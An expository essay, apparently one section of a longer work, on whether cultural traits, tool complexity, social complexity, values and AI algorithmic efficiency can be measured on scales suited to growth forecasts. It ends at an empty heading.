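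Measures of research effort have a similar problem. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include Nordhaus's lighting series among their cases but could not work out whose research to count. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and each drew on different fields. For Moore's law, they did choose which research to count, but their estimate of the rise in effort fell from 18-fold to eightfold when they excluded research unrelated to semiconductors.

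Models in which ideas feed their own growth face a deeper difficulty. In Romer's equation, a new design both allows firms to make a new product and helps researchers find further designs. Productivity statistics reflect only the first effect. A mathematical method or a laboratory technique may speed up research for decades before it affects output, while a better way of stacking shelves raises output at once and may help no researcher. Using A for both effects assumes that they rise together, and the weak link that Erdil and colleagues found between research and productivity gives little support for that.

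A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by predicting output instead of the stock of ideas, as Davidson does when he defines explosive growth by the growth rate of world output. Statisticians could check such a forecast, but they would first have to decide how to price the new goods that made the economy grow so fast.

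## Counts of cultural traits, tools and social complexity

Most of culture has no price, so economists' methods cannot measure it. Researchers who study cultural evolution define culture as any information that people learn from one another and can express in behaviour, including languages, laws, religions, songs, skills and technologies. To find out how fast culture grows, they have counted its products, the parts of tools and the institutions of whole societies.

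### Poems, discoveries and compound interest

In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, the sociologist Ogburn (1923) described how people add inventions to the existing stock and discard some older ones. He compared cultural growth to compound interest because new inventions appear more often as the stock grows.

In "The exponential increase of man's cultural output" (1947), Harvey Lehman published counts of "outstanding contributions" in eleven academic fields, including chemistry, geology and mathematics. Someone had to judge which contributions were outstanding, so his counts share the main weakness of Modis's milestones. Vaesen and Houkes add in *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) that a rising number of contributions does not show that culture became more complex.

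Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, began with historical records in which the number of poems, musical works or scientific discoveries grew exponentially. They modelled what could make such growth possible and concluded that existing culture must make people more creative, as well as being passed on.

A simple equation illustrates the argument:

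dC/dt = i + bC − mC

Here C is the number of items in a culture, i is the number of items people would create each year with no culture to draw on, b is the number of extra items each existing item helps them create each year, and m is the share of items lost each year. If b and m are both zero, C grows by i every year. If b is zero, i is 10 and m is 2%, C levels off at 500. C grows exponentially only if b is larger than m. If b is 3% and m is 2%, for example, its growth rate approaches 1% a year.

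Even then the feedback exponent is only 1, so C never becomes infinite at a finite date. That would take stronger feedback, such as output rising with C², which could happen if people created new items by combining pairs of old ones.

Exponentially growing counts are consistent with culture making people more creative, but they do not prove that it does. A growing population of equally creative poets would also write more poems every year. Lost works can create the same pattern even when output is constant. If poets write 100 poems every year and 1% of the surviving poems disappear each year, a historian who counts the survivors by date will find 100 from this year, 37 from a century ago and 13 from two centuries ago, as if output had grown by 1% a year.

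### What counts as one trait

Most of culture doesn't come as separate items the way poems do. A hunter's bow could be one cultural trait, or two if the wooden stave and the string count separately. The knot that holds the string isn't a part of the bow in the same sense, but someone has to learn to tie it. People who know the knot may also use it in nets and snares, so a researcher could count it once, once per tool, or not at all.

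In the 1970s, the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt proposed measuring tools by counting their techno-units, the different kinds of parts they contain. In the science writer Matt Ridley's examples of Pacific fishing gear, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one techno-unit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Such counts are repeatable and have a true zero, but a tool with more parts does not always take more knowledge to make or use.

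Vaesen and Houkes list nine definitions of technological complexity and show that they can give conflicting results. An automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one, but the driver has less to do. Each of the prehistoric wooden spears found at Schöningen in Germany is a single piece, but hunters needed great skill and a thorough knowledge of their prey to use them. Antler points have as many parts as stone points but are probably easier to make.

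Part counts can even fall because people have learned something. In 1983 the British company W&T Avery introduced a shop scale, and its engineers immediately began redesigning it for easier manufacture. The 1986 model did the same job with far fewer components. In *Cultural ratcheting results primarily from semantic compression*, Bryson similarly argues that culture advances mainly through more powerful concepts, which let people do more without having more to learn. For example, someone who understands place value can write any whole number with ten symbols, without needing a new one for each larger unit.

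### Stone tools over 3.3 million years

Stone tools provide the longest record of any technology. Archaeologists often measure their complexity in procedural units, which are manufacturing steps that each contribute something distinct to the finished tool, such as heating the stone or striking it with a hard hammer. Paige and Perreault's *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (2024) compared manufacturing sequences from the whole record with a baseline for what toolmakers could achieve without building on earlier generations' improvements. The baseline was estimated from the tools of other primates and from toolmaking experiments. Stone tools stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago, when their complexity rose above the baseline.

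Other evidence from the period supports this date. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) mentions hearths, controlled fire and wooden structures built with hafted tools (stone blades fixed to handles). But most wood and fibre has rotted away, so earlier toolmakers may have had complex technologies that left no trace.

The measured complexity of tools therefore grew little for most of those 3.3 million years, though people apparently did not keep forgetting how to make them. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, an early type of flaked stone tool, and found no gap long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the craft. This fits Enquist and colleagues' conclusion that people can pass culture on without making it grow exponentially.

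The trend also depends on which tools researchers sample. Vaesen and Houkes describe an earlier study by Perreault and co-authors, who examined tools considered typical of each period and found that the average number of steps needed to make them increased. But when archaeologists analysed 11,667 stone artefacts from a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores, from five layers spanning about 95,000 years, they found no change in the median number of blows needed to make one. Both results can hold because elaborate tools can appear in some places while toolmakers elsewhere go on making simple flakes. A forecaster would have to decide whether culture grows when its most complex product improves or only when the typical one does.

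### Population size and lost skills

Kremer treated Tasmania's isolation as evidence that small populations invent less. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that they also forget more. In his model, every learner copies the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or talent, and a larger group is more likely to include one of these. The average skill level z changes in each generation by

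Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. With α = 7 and β = 1, skill falls by 0.21 per generation in a group of 500 and rises by 0.48 in a group of 1,000. The break-even size is 616. For a harder skill with α = 8, it is 1,674.

Henrich's model implies much weaker feedback from population than Kremer's does. In Kremer's simple model, a thousand times as many people produce a thousand times as many ideas. In Henrich's example, going from a thousand people to a million makes skill grow only 15 times as fast. Henrich's measure of skill has no natural zero, because his equation uses only differences in skill.

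*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes both the model and its main example, Tasmania. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, not from the best performer in the group. When simulated learners copy only a parent, or copy whatever behaviour is most common, population size no longer affects skill. Bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and a maker only had to break a long bone and rub the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on to make woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to produce.

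If Vaesen and colleagues are right, the Tasmanians lost a tool but not the capacity for complex work. That would also weaken one detail of Kremer's ranking of the five isolated regions, because he cited the loss of bone tools as a sign that Tasmania had fallen behind.

The best-known evidence for a population effect comes from Oceania. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, compared the fishing gear of ten island societies around the time of first European contact. Kline and Boyd chose islands because earlier tests had used continental peoples whose contact with their neighbours was unknown. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more parts per tool. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Between these two extremes, each doubling of population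 corresponds to about 24% more kinds of tool.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar pattern for 40 farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts, when all quantities were measured on logarithmic scales. The risk of food shortage did not explain the pattern.

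Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other possible cause. Only two of them, the Oceanian study and one of food-producing groups, supported a population effect. In four of the others, tool complexity was related only to environmental risk. Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies have more specialists, who can master complex crafts because they practise little else. Neither of the two supportive studies separated the effect of specialists from the effect Henrich proposed. The studies may disagree partly because societies differ. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) cites evidence that population size predicts tool repertoires better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

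An experiment also went against Henrich's prediction. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants built paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved over the generations only when participants had a single predecessor. Studying the planes of several predecessors may have overwhelmed participants' memory. Paper planes are a simple craft, so the result is weak evidence about technologies that depend on specialists, but it shows that access to more culture does not automatically help people build on it.

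### When culture can shrink

Losses matter to a forecast because they can determine whether growth continues. In the equation above, with i = 10, b = 3% and m = 2%, a culture grows without limit. If the loss rate rises to 4%, the culture settles at 1,000 items. A model without losses can fit the period of growth perfectly well, because only the difference between b and m can be estimated from data on the total, but it would give no warning of the change.

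Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, built a simulation in which decline and collapse are possible. They represent a society's technology as a string of 0s and 1s, and its needs, problems and goals as another. The closer the match between the strings, the more effective the technology. The society's resources in each generation are

R = C_S E − C_T (1 − E)

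where C_S and C_T are the lengths of the needs string and the technology string, and E is the quality of the match, from 0 to 1. If both strings have length 10 and match at 80%, the society gains 8 units, loses 2 and has 6 left. If they match at only 50%, nothing is left.

Random changes that lengthen, shorten or alter either string use up resources. The society adopts some changes regardless of their effect and others only if they improve the match between the strings. Across all the settings tested, about 98% of runs ended because the society exhausted its resources. With the most favourable combination of settings, 11.4% of runs lasted the full 10,000 generations. Lasting growth required new needs as well as better technology, and enough selection to keep the two matched.

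The 98% is a share of simulated runs, many with deliberately extreme settings, not an estimate of how often real societies fail. The model is more useful for showing what acceleration requires. A richer society can try more changes, so growth speeds up once it is under way. But resources never exceed the length of the needs string. If each unit of resources allows one change, and each change adds at most one digit, the string can at most double in a generation. So even the most successful simulated society grows no faster than exponentially.

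### Seshat's single dimension

Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological information, covers whole societies instead of single tools. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) used it to compare 414 polities, independent political units ranging from villages to empires. The researchers chose three places in each of ten world regions: one where centralized states had appeared early, one late and one in between. At hundred-year intervals, from the beginnings of farming to the eve of industrialization in most places, research assistants recorded which polity controlled each place and coded that polity's features. Historians and archaeologists guided and checked their work.

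The 51 variables cover nine characteristics: population, territory, the size of the largest settlement, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, specialized texts, and money. Many record only whether something, such as professional judges or a court building, was present. Turchin and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several variables that captures as much of their variation as possible. A single sum captured 77% of the variation in the nine characteristics. All nine contributed about equally, so this sum is close to an average of them.

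Turchin and colleagues checked whether the pattern held worldwide by leaving out one region at a time and predicting its societies from the rest. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, typical accuracy was 0.91 for North America, 0.53 for Europe and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The test could include only societies with complete records, and Australia and Oceania together had just one. About 3,700 of the 21,000 data points were missing. The researchers filled these gaps with plausible values, mostly calculated from the relations among known characteristics, and repeated the analysis 20 times with different values. This allows for uncertainty, but it assumes that poorly documented societies followed the same relations as well-documented ones.

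The 77% refers to the nine chosen characteristics, not to culture as a whole. Turchin and colleagues note that the score leaves out the intricate marriage rules of the Aranda in Australia and the norms that let Turkana herders in East Africa assemble large raiding parties without a central authority. Other researchers object that measures of this type favour hierarchical societies over those that share power more widely.

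### Why the score has no growth rate

Turchin and colleagues rescaled their score to run from 0 to 10. A society that moves from 2 to 4 has not doubled its complexity, because 0 marks the lowest score in the sample, not an absence of social organization. If they added a simpler society, 2.5 points below the old minimum, and rescaled again, the same two scores would become 3.6 and 5.2, and the apparent growth would fall from 100% to 44%.

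Better data would not solve this problem. Adding a constant to a variable, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change its correlation with other variables. A score derived only from correlations therefore contains no information about where zero lies. Such a score is at best on an interval scale, but a growth model needs a ratio scale.

How the components are measured also shapes the curve. Population, territory and settlement size enter as logarithms, so a rise from 10,000 people to 100,000 counts as much as a rise from one million to ten million, and exponential population growth looks like a straight line. A variable that records only presence or absence stops rising once a society has the feature, so a society that already had judges, bureaucrats, writing and coins could transform its technology and gain few points.

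One point may also not mean the same thing throughout the scale. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020) finds that polities first grew mainly in size, then developed better record-keeping and economic systems, and then grew in size again. If so, a point near the bottom of the scale represents a different kind of change from a point near the middle. In *The two types of society* (2020), Miranda and Freeman analysed 271 societies from an improved version of the data and found two broad types with five subgroups. Turchin and colleagues had seen signs of a similar division between large and small societies. A single score can rank societies of both types, but it makes the change from one type to the other look like a series of equal steps.

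Independent checks are still scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a 2026 review of quantitative and theoretical research on history, identifies 16 works on the evolution of social complexity. Eight are quantitative, and six of those use the Seshat database.

The database is better suited to showing when complexity rose or fell. Most places had long periods of little change, sudden rises and some steep declines. It misses other declines because when a polity collapsed, a large neighbour immediately took over the territory. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (2021) also finds that rises have been more common than falls. This supports an upward trend, but not a smooth curve that someone could extend to a future date.

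### Whether culture as a whole is cumulative

When Vaesen and Houkes looked for evidence that technology generally becomes more complex, they found usable data only on stone tools, software, cooking recipes and patents. European recipes gained steps and ingredients between the Middle Ages and modern times. Patents filed between 1835 and 2005 came to combine more types of technology. Computer programs grew longer, but their parts did not, on average, connect to a larger share of the other parts. Vaesen and Houkes concluded that the evidence could neither confirm nor refute a general trend, partly because most of it came from modern Western societies.

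They also warn that average complexity can rise without any tendency towards improvement. A tool cannot have fewer than one part. If tools start at that minimum, and each generation is equally likely to add a part or remove one, some lineages will drift upwards but none can fall below one part. The average then grows with the square root of time, reaching about 8 parts above the minimum after 100 generations and about 80 after 10,000. A forecaster who saw only the rising average might infer that cultural growth was self-reinforcing, even though nothing in the process depends on existing knowledge.

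In *Is human culture cumulative?* (2021), Vaesen and Houkes extended their doubts from complexity to usefulness. They argue that there is too little evidence to test whether human culture generally accumulates beneficial changes. Buckley explains in *Studying Cultural Change, With Data* that they ask whether accumulation is characteristic of human culture or only occasional, and do not deny that it happens.

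Part of the disagreement is over what makes culture cumulative, and *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) quotes several definitions. One requires innovations to make a population's repertoire more complex. Another requires only that people build on earlier innovations, and a third requires that they end up with behaviour no individual could have invented alone. Avery's simplified scale meets the second definition but not the first.

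Rawlings, Flynn and Wood (2021) argue in *We are all capable of cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply to Vaesen and Houkes, that people have the capacity for cumulative culture but do not need to use it all the time. That would explain why some crafts stay the same for thousands of years while others change quickly. It would also mean that the rate of accumulation depends on what people need and how they live, so a forecaster could not treat it as constant.

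## Values: how much is produced and what people care about

Culture also includes values, and Sandberg named "pure value" alongside knowledge and culture as something that might keep growing. Writers on the singularity use "value" to mean either an amount, such as how well off people are or how much worth they create, or what people care about, such as freedom, obedience or the welfare of animals. The two can change independently, so a society can produce more of what it values while still caring about the same things.

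### Utility and its zero point

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed what is now the standard way to measure how much someone values something. They showed how to derive numbers, called utilities, from choices between gambles. Suppose someone likes a concert best, dinner out second and an evening at home least. We can set the utility of the evening at home at 0 and the concert at 100. If the person is indifferent between dinner and a gamble with a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of staying home, dinner has a utility of 60.

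Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for every outcome if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A consistent person always chooses the gamble with the highest average utility. As Sandberg and Manheim (2021) explain in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, a ranking alone shows that A is better than B, but not whether a 1% chance of A is better than B for certain.

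The 0 and the 100 were arbitrary. If the evening at home gets 10 and the concert 110, the dinner gets 70, and the person makes the same choices. Utility is therefore on an interval scale, so its growth rate is undefined. A rise from 10 to 20 is 100% growth, but adding 100 to every utility makes it a rise from 110 to 120, which is 9% growth.

Utilities of this kind allow people to compare the sizes of gains, but not to call one thing twice as valuable as another. A rise from 20 to 40 is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20, wherever the zero is. Sandberg and Manheim mistakenly write at one point that people can also call one thing twice as valuable as another, though they note that doubling every utility or adding 17 to it leaves the preferences unchanged. Each person's scale also has an arbitrary unit, so adding up the utilities of a whole society requires a further assumption about how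 one person's unit compares with another's.

A ratio scale of welfare would need a natural zero and a unit that is the same for everyone. The usual candidates for zero are a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, or a life that is neither better nor worse for the person than no life at all. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as the unit. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has developed this idea and argues that researchers can measure happiness from a neutral zero and compare it between people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman also used a neutral point as zero when he proposed adding up people's feelings from moment to moment.

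If happiness is measured by counting just-noticeable steps up from neutral, "twice as happy" has a meaning. But this method assumes that all steps are equally large, and a person with finer perception may notice more steps in the same rise. The scale would also leave little room for explosive growth. If someone can distinguish 300 steps between neutral and bliss and is now at step 100, their happiness can at most triple. Once everyone reached their limit, total welfare could grow only through more people, longer lives or different kinds of minds.

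### Value per atom

The economist Robin Hanson and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argue from economic output that growth in value must end fairly soon. At 2% a year, output doubles about every 35 years, and after 10,000 years it would be about 10^86 times as large as today. Karnofsky writes in *This Can't Go On* that our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^16 economies the size of today's world economy. Most of those atoms would also be out of reach in that time, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

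Hanson had made the argument in 2009 using a faster growth rate. In *Limits To Growth*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumed that the economy keeps doubling every 15 years. It would then grow by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years, and each atom within a million light-years would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

He was answering the economist Bryan Caplan, who had written on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter". Caplan asked why growth could not continue forever in virtual reality, where everyone could rule a simulated utopia. Gale Pooley makes a similar point in Cato Unbound's *How Markets Create Value* (2021), citing the economist Thomas Sowell's remark that cavemen had the same natural resources as people today.

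Caplan and Pooley are right that physics doesn't determine how many dollars an atom is worth. A printed novel and a blank notebook of the same weight have about the same number of atoms but can differ in value. But if the supply of atoms is limited, continued growth requires people to value the things made from them more and more, without limit. Whether people could do that is partly a question of psychology, which Hanson and Karnofsky both test with gambles.

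Hanson imagines someone at subsistence level whose utility is the square root of their living standard. This person can accept today's average living standard, which is 20 times higher, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive a living standard 10^140 times higher if every die shows a 1. The certain offer has a utility of √20, or about 4.5. The gamble has an average utility of about 11, of which 10 comes from the 1 in 10^69 chance of a utility of 10^70, so the person should roll the dice. Hanson thinks no experience is enjoyable enough for real people to make this choice.

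This result depends on the square-root utility function. If utility is instead 1 − 1/c, where c is the living standard as a multiple of subsistence, the certain offer has a utility of 0.95. Even an infinite living standard has a utility of only 1, so the person refuses any gamble with less than a 95% chance of winning. People who refuse Hanson's dice may have utility with an upper limit. Their refusal is good evidence that human welfare cannot rise by such factors, but it does not show that income cannot.

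Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, avoids this problem by defining growth as growth in whatever is actually valuable about output. He asks readers to imagine that the best second of their lives was worth as much as everything the world economy produces in a year, and that every second of a "perfect year" is that good. His figure for the number of seconds in a year is ten times too high. With the correct number, about 3 × 10^7, a galaxy in which every atom was a person having a perfect year would be worth about 3 × 10^77 of today's world economies. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another thousand years, each person's year would have to become about 400 million times better than perfect.

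Karnofsky does not call this a proof, and he accepts that a redesigned mind might value some experience that highly. But he expects a civilization able to design such minds to approach the limits of what is possible quickly, rather than grow at 2% a year for thousands of years. Hanson limited his claim in his book *The Age of Em*. According to Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he called such growth physically impossible at least for "value gains of human-like psychologies".

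Caplan answered Hanson's numbers with another thought experiment. In *Robin's Atoms*, on Econlib, he imagines a universe whose only inhabitant is a god inside a perfect virtual reality, and asks why that person's living standard is not infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied by asking whether anyone would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of such a life.

Sandberg and Manheim argue more generally that, in a finite universe, a very large finite number is enough to represent the value of an "infinitely better" outcome. For example, some people would refuse to trade a human life for any number of bananas, as if a life were infinitely valuable. But the galaxy has only enough mass for about 2 × 10^43 bananas, so a life worth slightly more than that many would outweigh every pile of bananas that could exist.

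A finite limit on value can be too high to constrain growth. They calculate that the galaxy could store a number with about 3 × 10^133 digits, while 100,000 years of 2% growth would multiply output by a number with only 861 digits. Their stricter limit depends on how much value a person can produce. They suppose that the entire mass of the galaxy is turned into people who each produce 10^100 dollars' worth of value a year. Over 100,000 years, even that much value amounts to an annual return of only about 0.3% on everything people could invest today.

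### What grows when real GDP grows

Hanson and Karnofsky take a growth rate from economic statistics and apply it to value. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) may not be an amount of value. Its growth rate is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. It tracks welfare reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and splits their spending the same way at every income. Even then, Trammell adds, doubling the quantity of every good does not double utility in any meaningful sense.

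In his example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well, so they are better off. But they spend a growing share of their income on music, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, people have the same food as if quartets had never been invented, yet real GDP is lower than it would have been. Two societies with identical goods can therefore have different real GDPs because of their histories, and a better price index would not solve this problem.

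In another of Trammell's models, new goods arrive all the time. Output per worker of each good rises along a hyperbola and becomes infinite on a date specific to that good (a finite-time singularity), after which the good is free. Trammell compares this to old books, which anyone can now copy digitally at no cost. By the time a good becomes free, people have moved their spending to newer, scarcer goods, and real GDP grows exponentially, at a constant 400% per period. Under the utility function he assumes, utility grows linearly and equals t + ½ after t periods.

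New goods are also the best reason to think welfare could keep rising. In a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. More horses bring people closer to a ceiling on their welfare, but no number of them would make up for the lack of modern medicine. A sufficiently different product raises the ceiling. If the range of products keeps expanding along with consumption, welfare per person could in principle grow without bound. Sandberg and Manheim would object that there can be only finitely many products, because matter can be arranged in only finitely many ways.

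GDP can grow steadily without an exponential increase in anything people enjoy. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, tries to explain how growth can be stable when the number of new goods per unit of time is constant. If an economy worked like that, 10,000 years of 2% growth would not mean 10^86 times as much value. The calculation about atoms is therefore a strong argument against 2% growth in welfare for that long, but a much weaker one against 2% growth in measured GDP. It is also little help in judging whether a singularity will happen this century, because it limits how far growth can go, not how fast it gets there. Karnofsky himself takes seriously the possibility that growth will explode and then run into the limits.

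### Surveys of what people care about

The World Values Survey is the longest international record of what people value. Since 1981 its interviewers have asked representative samples of adults about religion, politics, family and morality, and its eighth round was scheduled for 2024 to 2026. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used the first seven rounds in a 2024 study, which Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift* summarizes. They included 406,185 people from the 76 countries with at least two rounds, and the 40 questions about values asked in every round.

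Jackson and Medvedev converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country and measured the spread of the averages in each round. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. In each country's first survey, 39% of people in Australia and 32% in Pakistan chose obedience. In the latest surveys, 18% chose it in Australia and 49% in Pakistan.

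The countries moved apart mainly on questions about personal freedom and tolerance, where rich Western countries changed most. Overcoming Bias reports that a single factor closely related to these questions accounts for 65% of the variation in values. The divergence also slowed. In 33 countries with data for all three decades, values became more distinctive from the 1990s to the 2000s, but not measurably more from the 2000s to the 2010s.

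These results show the direction and spread of values, but neither is a quantity that could accumulate and speed up its own growth. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means always justifiable, Australia's average rating of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74. The rating cannot go above 1, and reversing the scale to measure disapproval would turn the rise into a decline. Spread has a true zero, when all countries agree completely, but Jackson and Medvedev measured it with the standard deviation, which cannot exceed 0.5 on this scale.

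Values also trade off against one another, whereas a society can learn chemistry without forgetting arithmetic. Parents who put more weight on independence, for example, usually put less on obedience. The survey's question about children builds in this trade-off by letting respondents choose no more than five qualities, so more people can choose imagination without the total number of choices rising.

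### The widening moral circle

Some philosophers and historians think that one aspect of values accumulates. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral concern has spread from family and tribe to nations, to all of humanity and increasingly to animals. He believed that reasoning drives this process, since people who justify their conduct to others find it hard to explain why only their own group should count. If he is right, changes in values have a direction that does not depend on the observer's taste, and each extension of moral concern could make the next easier.

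Psychologists have tried to measure how far people's moral concern extends. The Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Charlie Crimston and co-authors published in 2016, lists 30 entities, such as a family member, a foreigner, a chicken and a coral reef. Participants place each one in an inner circle (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside the circle (0), for a total score between 0 and 90. Researchers can use these scores to tell whether one person's concern extends further than another's, but the maximum depends on how many entities they listed. Adding more animals to the list would also raise a vegetarian's score without any change in their views.

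Counting the beings inside the moral circle would give a measure with a true zero and no fixed maximum. But the count would depend almost entirely on small creatures. There are about 8 billion people and, on a common estimate, 10 quintillion insects. A society that gave insects even slight moral weight would enlarge its circle more than a billionfold, while abolishing slavery would barely change the count. Weighting each being by how much people care about it would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

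The moral circle has also shrunk in places. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out that many societies once felt strong obligations to gods, ancestors and the dead, and that modern people have largely dropped these obligations. Whether this counts as a loss depends on whether such beings have interests that can be harmed. Measuring moral progress therefore requires a moral judgment about which beings count.

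### The complexity of human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in his complexity of value thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short program could specify what people care about. He therefore argues that programmers could not give an AI system human values by writing down a few simple rules. In one of his examples, a mind with every human value except the desire for novelty might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever, which most people would consider a terrible future.

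His main argument is that evolution gave people many separate drives rather than a single goal. These drives, such as curiosity, friendship and a taste for sweet food, helped their ancestors reproduce. A hedonist can object that only happiness matters, so the list reduces to one short rule. Supporters of the thesis reply that the rule only looks short, because a program would have to specify which states of which brains count as happy.

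Biology suggests a rough upper limit on the complexity of human values. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so everything innate must fit into about 6 billion bits plus a description of how a body develops. Thomas Landauer's estimate of an adult's memory adds about a billion bits for what a person has learned. There is no comparable lower limit, because Chaitin's result implies that nobody could prove that a precise description of human values has a complexity of more than a few thousand bits, even if it does. Short descriptions have failed so far, which is evidence for the thesis, but someone may still find a better one.

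Even an exact figure for the complexity of a society's values would not measure how much value the society produces. A person who chose preferences by tossing coins could have more complex values than a saint. Growth in complexity would not show improvement either, since people might add arbitrary taboos, or might simplify their values by replacing ten special rules with one principle they like better. The complexity of value thesis describes how hard it is to specify a set of values, and Yudkowsky's argument does not require that set to grow.

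### Counting values in conversations

A more direct approach is to list values and count them. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Values in the Wild* for Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers involved substantial judgment. Another instance of Claude then labelled the values in each conversation. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or important that appeared to influence a response, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries". To protect privacy, they removed labels that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which left 3,307 different values.

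Huang and colleagues then grouped similar labels with k-means clustering, in which the researcher chooses the number of groups. They repeated this to build a hierarchy, and each level has a different number of groups. For comparison, the table includes two well-known lists of human values, by the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz.

| What counts as one value | Total |
|---|---|
| A separate label | 3,307 |
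| A cluster of similar labels | 266 |
| A cluster of those clusters | 26 |
| A top-level category, such as "social" or "practical" | 5 |
| An entry on Rokeach's list | 36 |
| An entry on Schwartz's list | 10 to 19, depending on the version |

Claude's values fall into about as many second-level clusters as there are entries on the human lists, so the larger total does not show that Claude has more values than people do. The labels also overlap. The ten values users expressed most often include both "clarity" and "clear communication". "Autonomy" appears in separate forms for individuals, teams, patients and learners, which could count as one value or four. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the extracted values, which shows that the labels fitted the conversations but does not show that they were distinct.

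Claude's total would probably rise with a larger sample. Three-quarters of the labels appeared less than 0.04% of the time, and with more conversations, more of these rare labels would pass the privacy filter. The study also found 2,483 values among users, but that figure includes only values they stated explicitly, while Claude's total includes values implied by its answers. Comparing the two totals would therefore mostly show the effect of the different counting rules.

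The frequencies are more informative than the total. Five labels, including "helpfulness" and "professionalism", made up nearly 24% of the values Claude expressed. If researchers repeated the study each year with the same 266 clusters, they could see which values became more or less common. Like the World Values Survey, this would measure the direction of change. The total could not rise above 266, because the clusters would be fixed.

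## Algorithmic efficiency and task length as measures of AI know-how

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion use the computing power a developer needs to reach a given result, and how much less a better method would need, instead of counting knowledge, culture or values. Researchers can measure this without deciding how many ideas a method contains. For example, if a new way of training an AI model reaches the old model's test score with a third of the computing power, it is three times as efficient.

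### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency gain. Eli's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives growth rates of 4.5 times a year for training compute and 6.3 times a year for software efficiency. These rates multiply, so effective compute would grow about 28 times a year.

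*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to track algorithmic progress: how far the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen, and how far capability has risen for a fixed amount of compute. The second requires a capability scale on which distances are meaningful, but the first only requires researchers to recognize when two models perform equally well. They can then compare the models' operation counts, which are on a ratio scale.

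Researchers still have to decide which operations to count. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from an earlier language model, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities with only 3% as much training compute. The efficiency gain is more than 30-fold if we count only DistilBERT's own training, but it disappears if we include BERT's, because the total is then 103% of BERT's compute. Training data raise a similar question. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data, which took human labour, and often further computing, to produce.

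### Estimates from existing models

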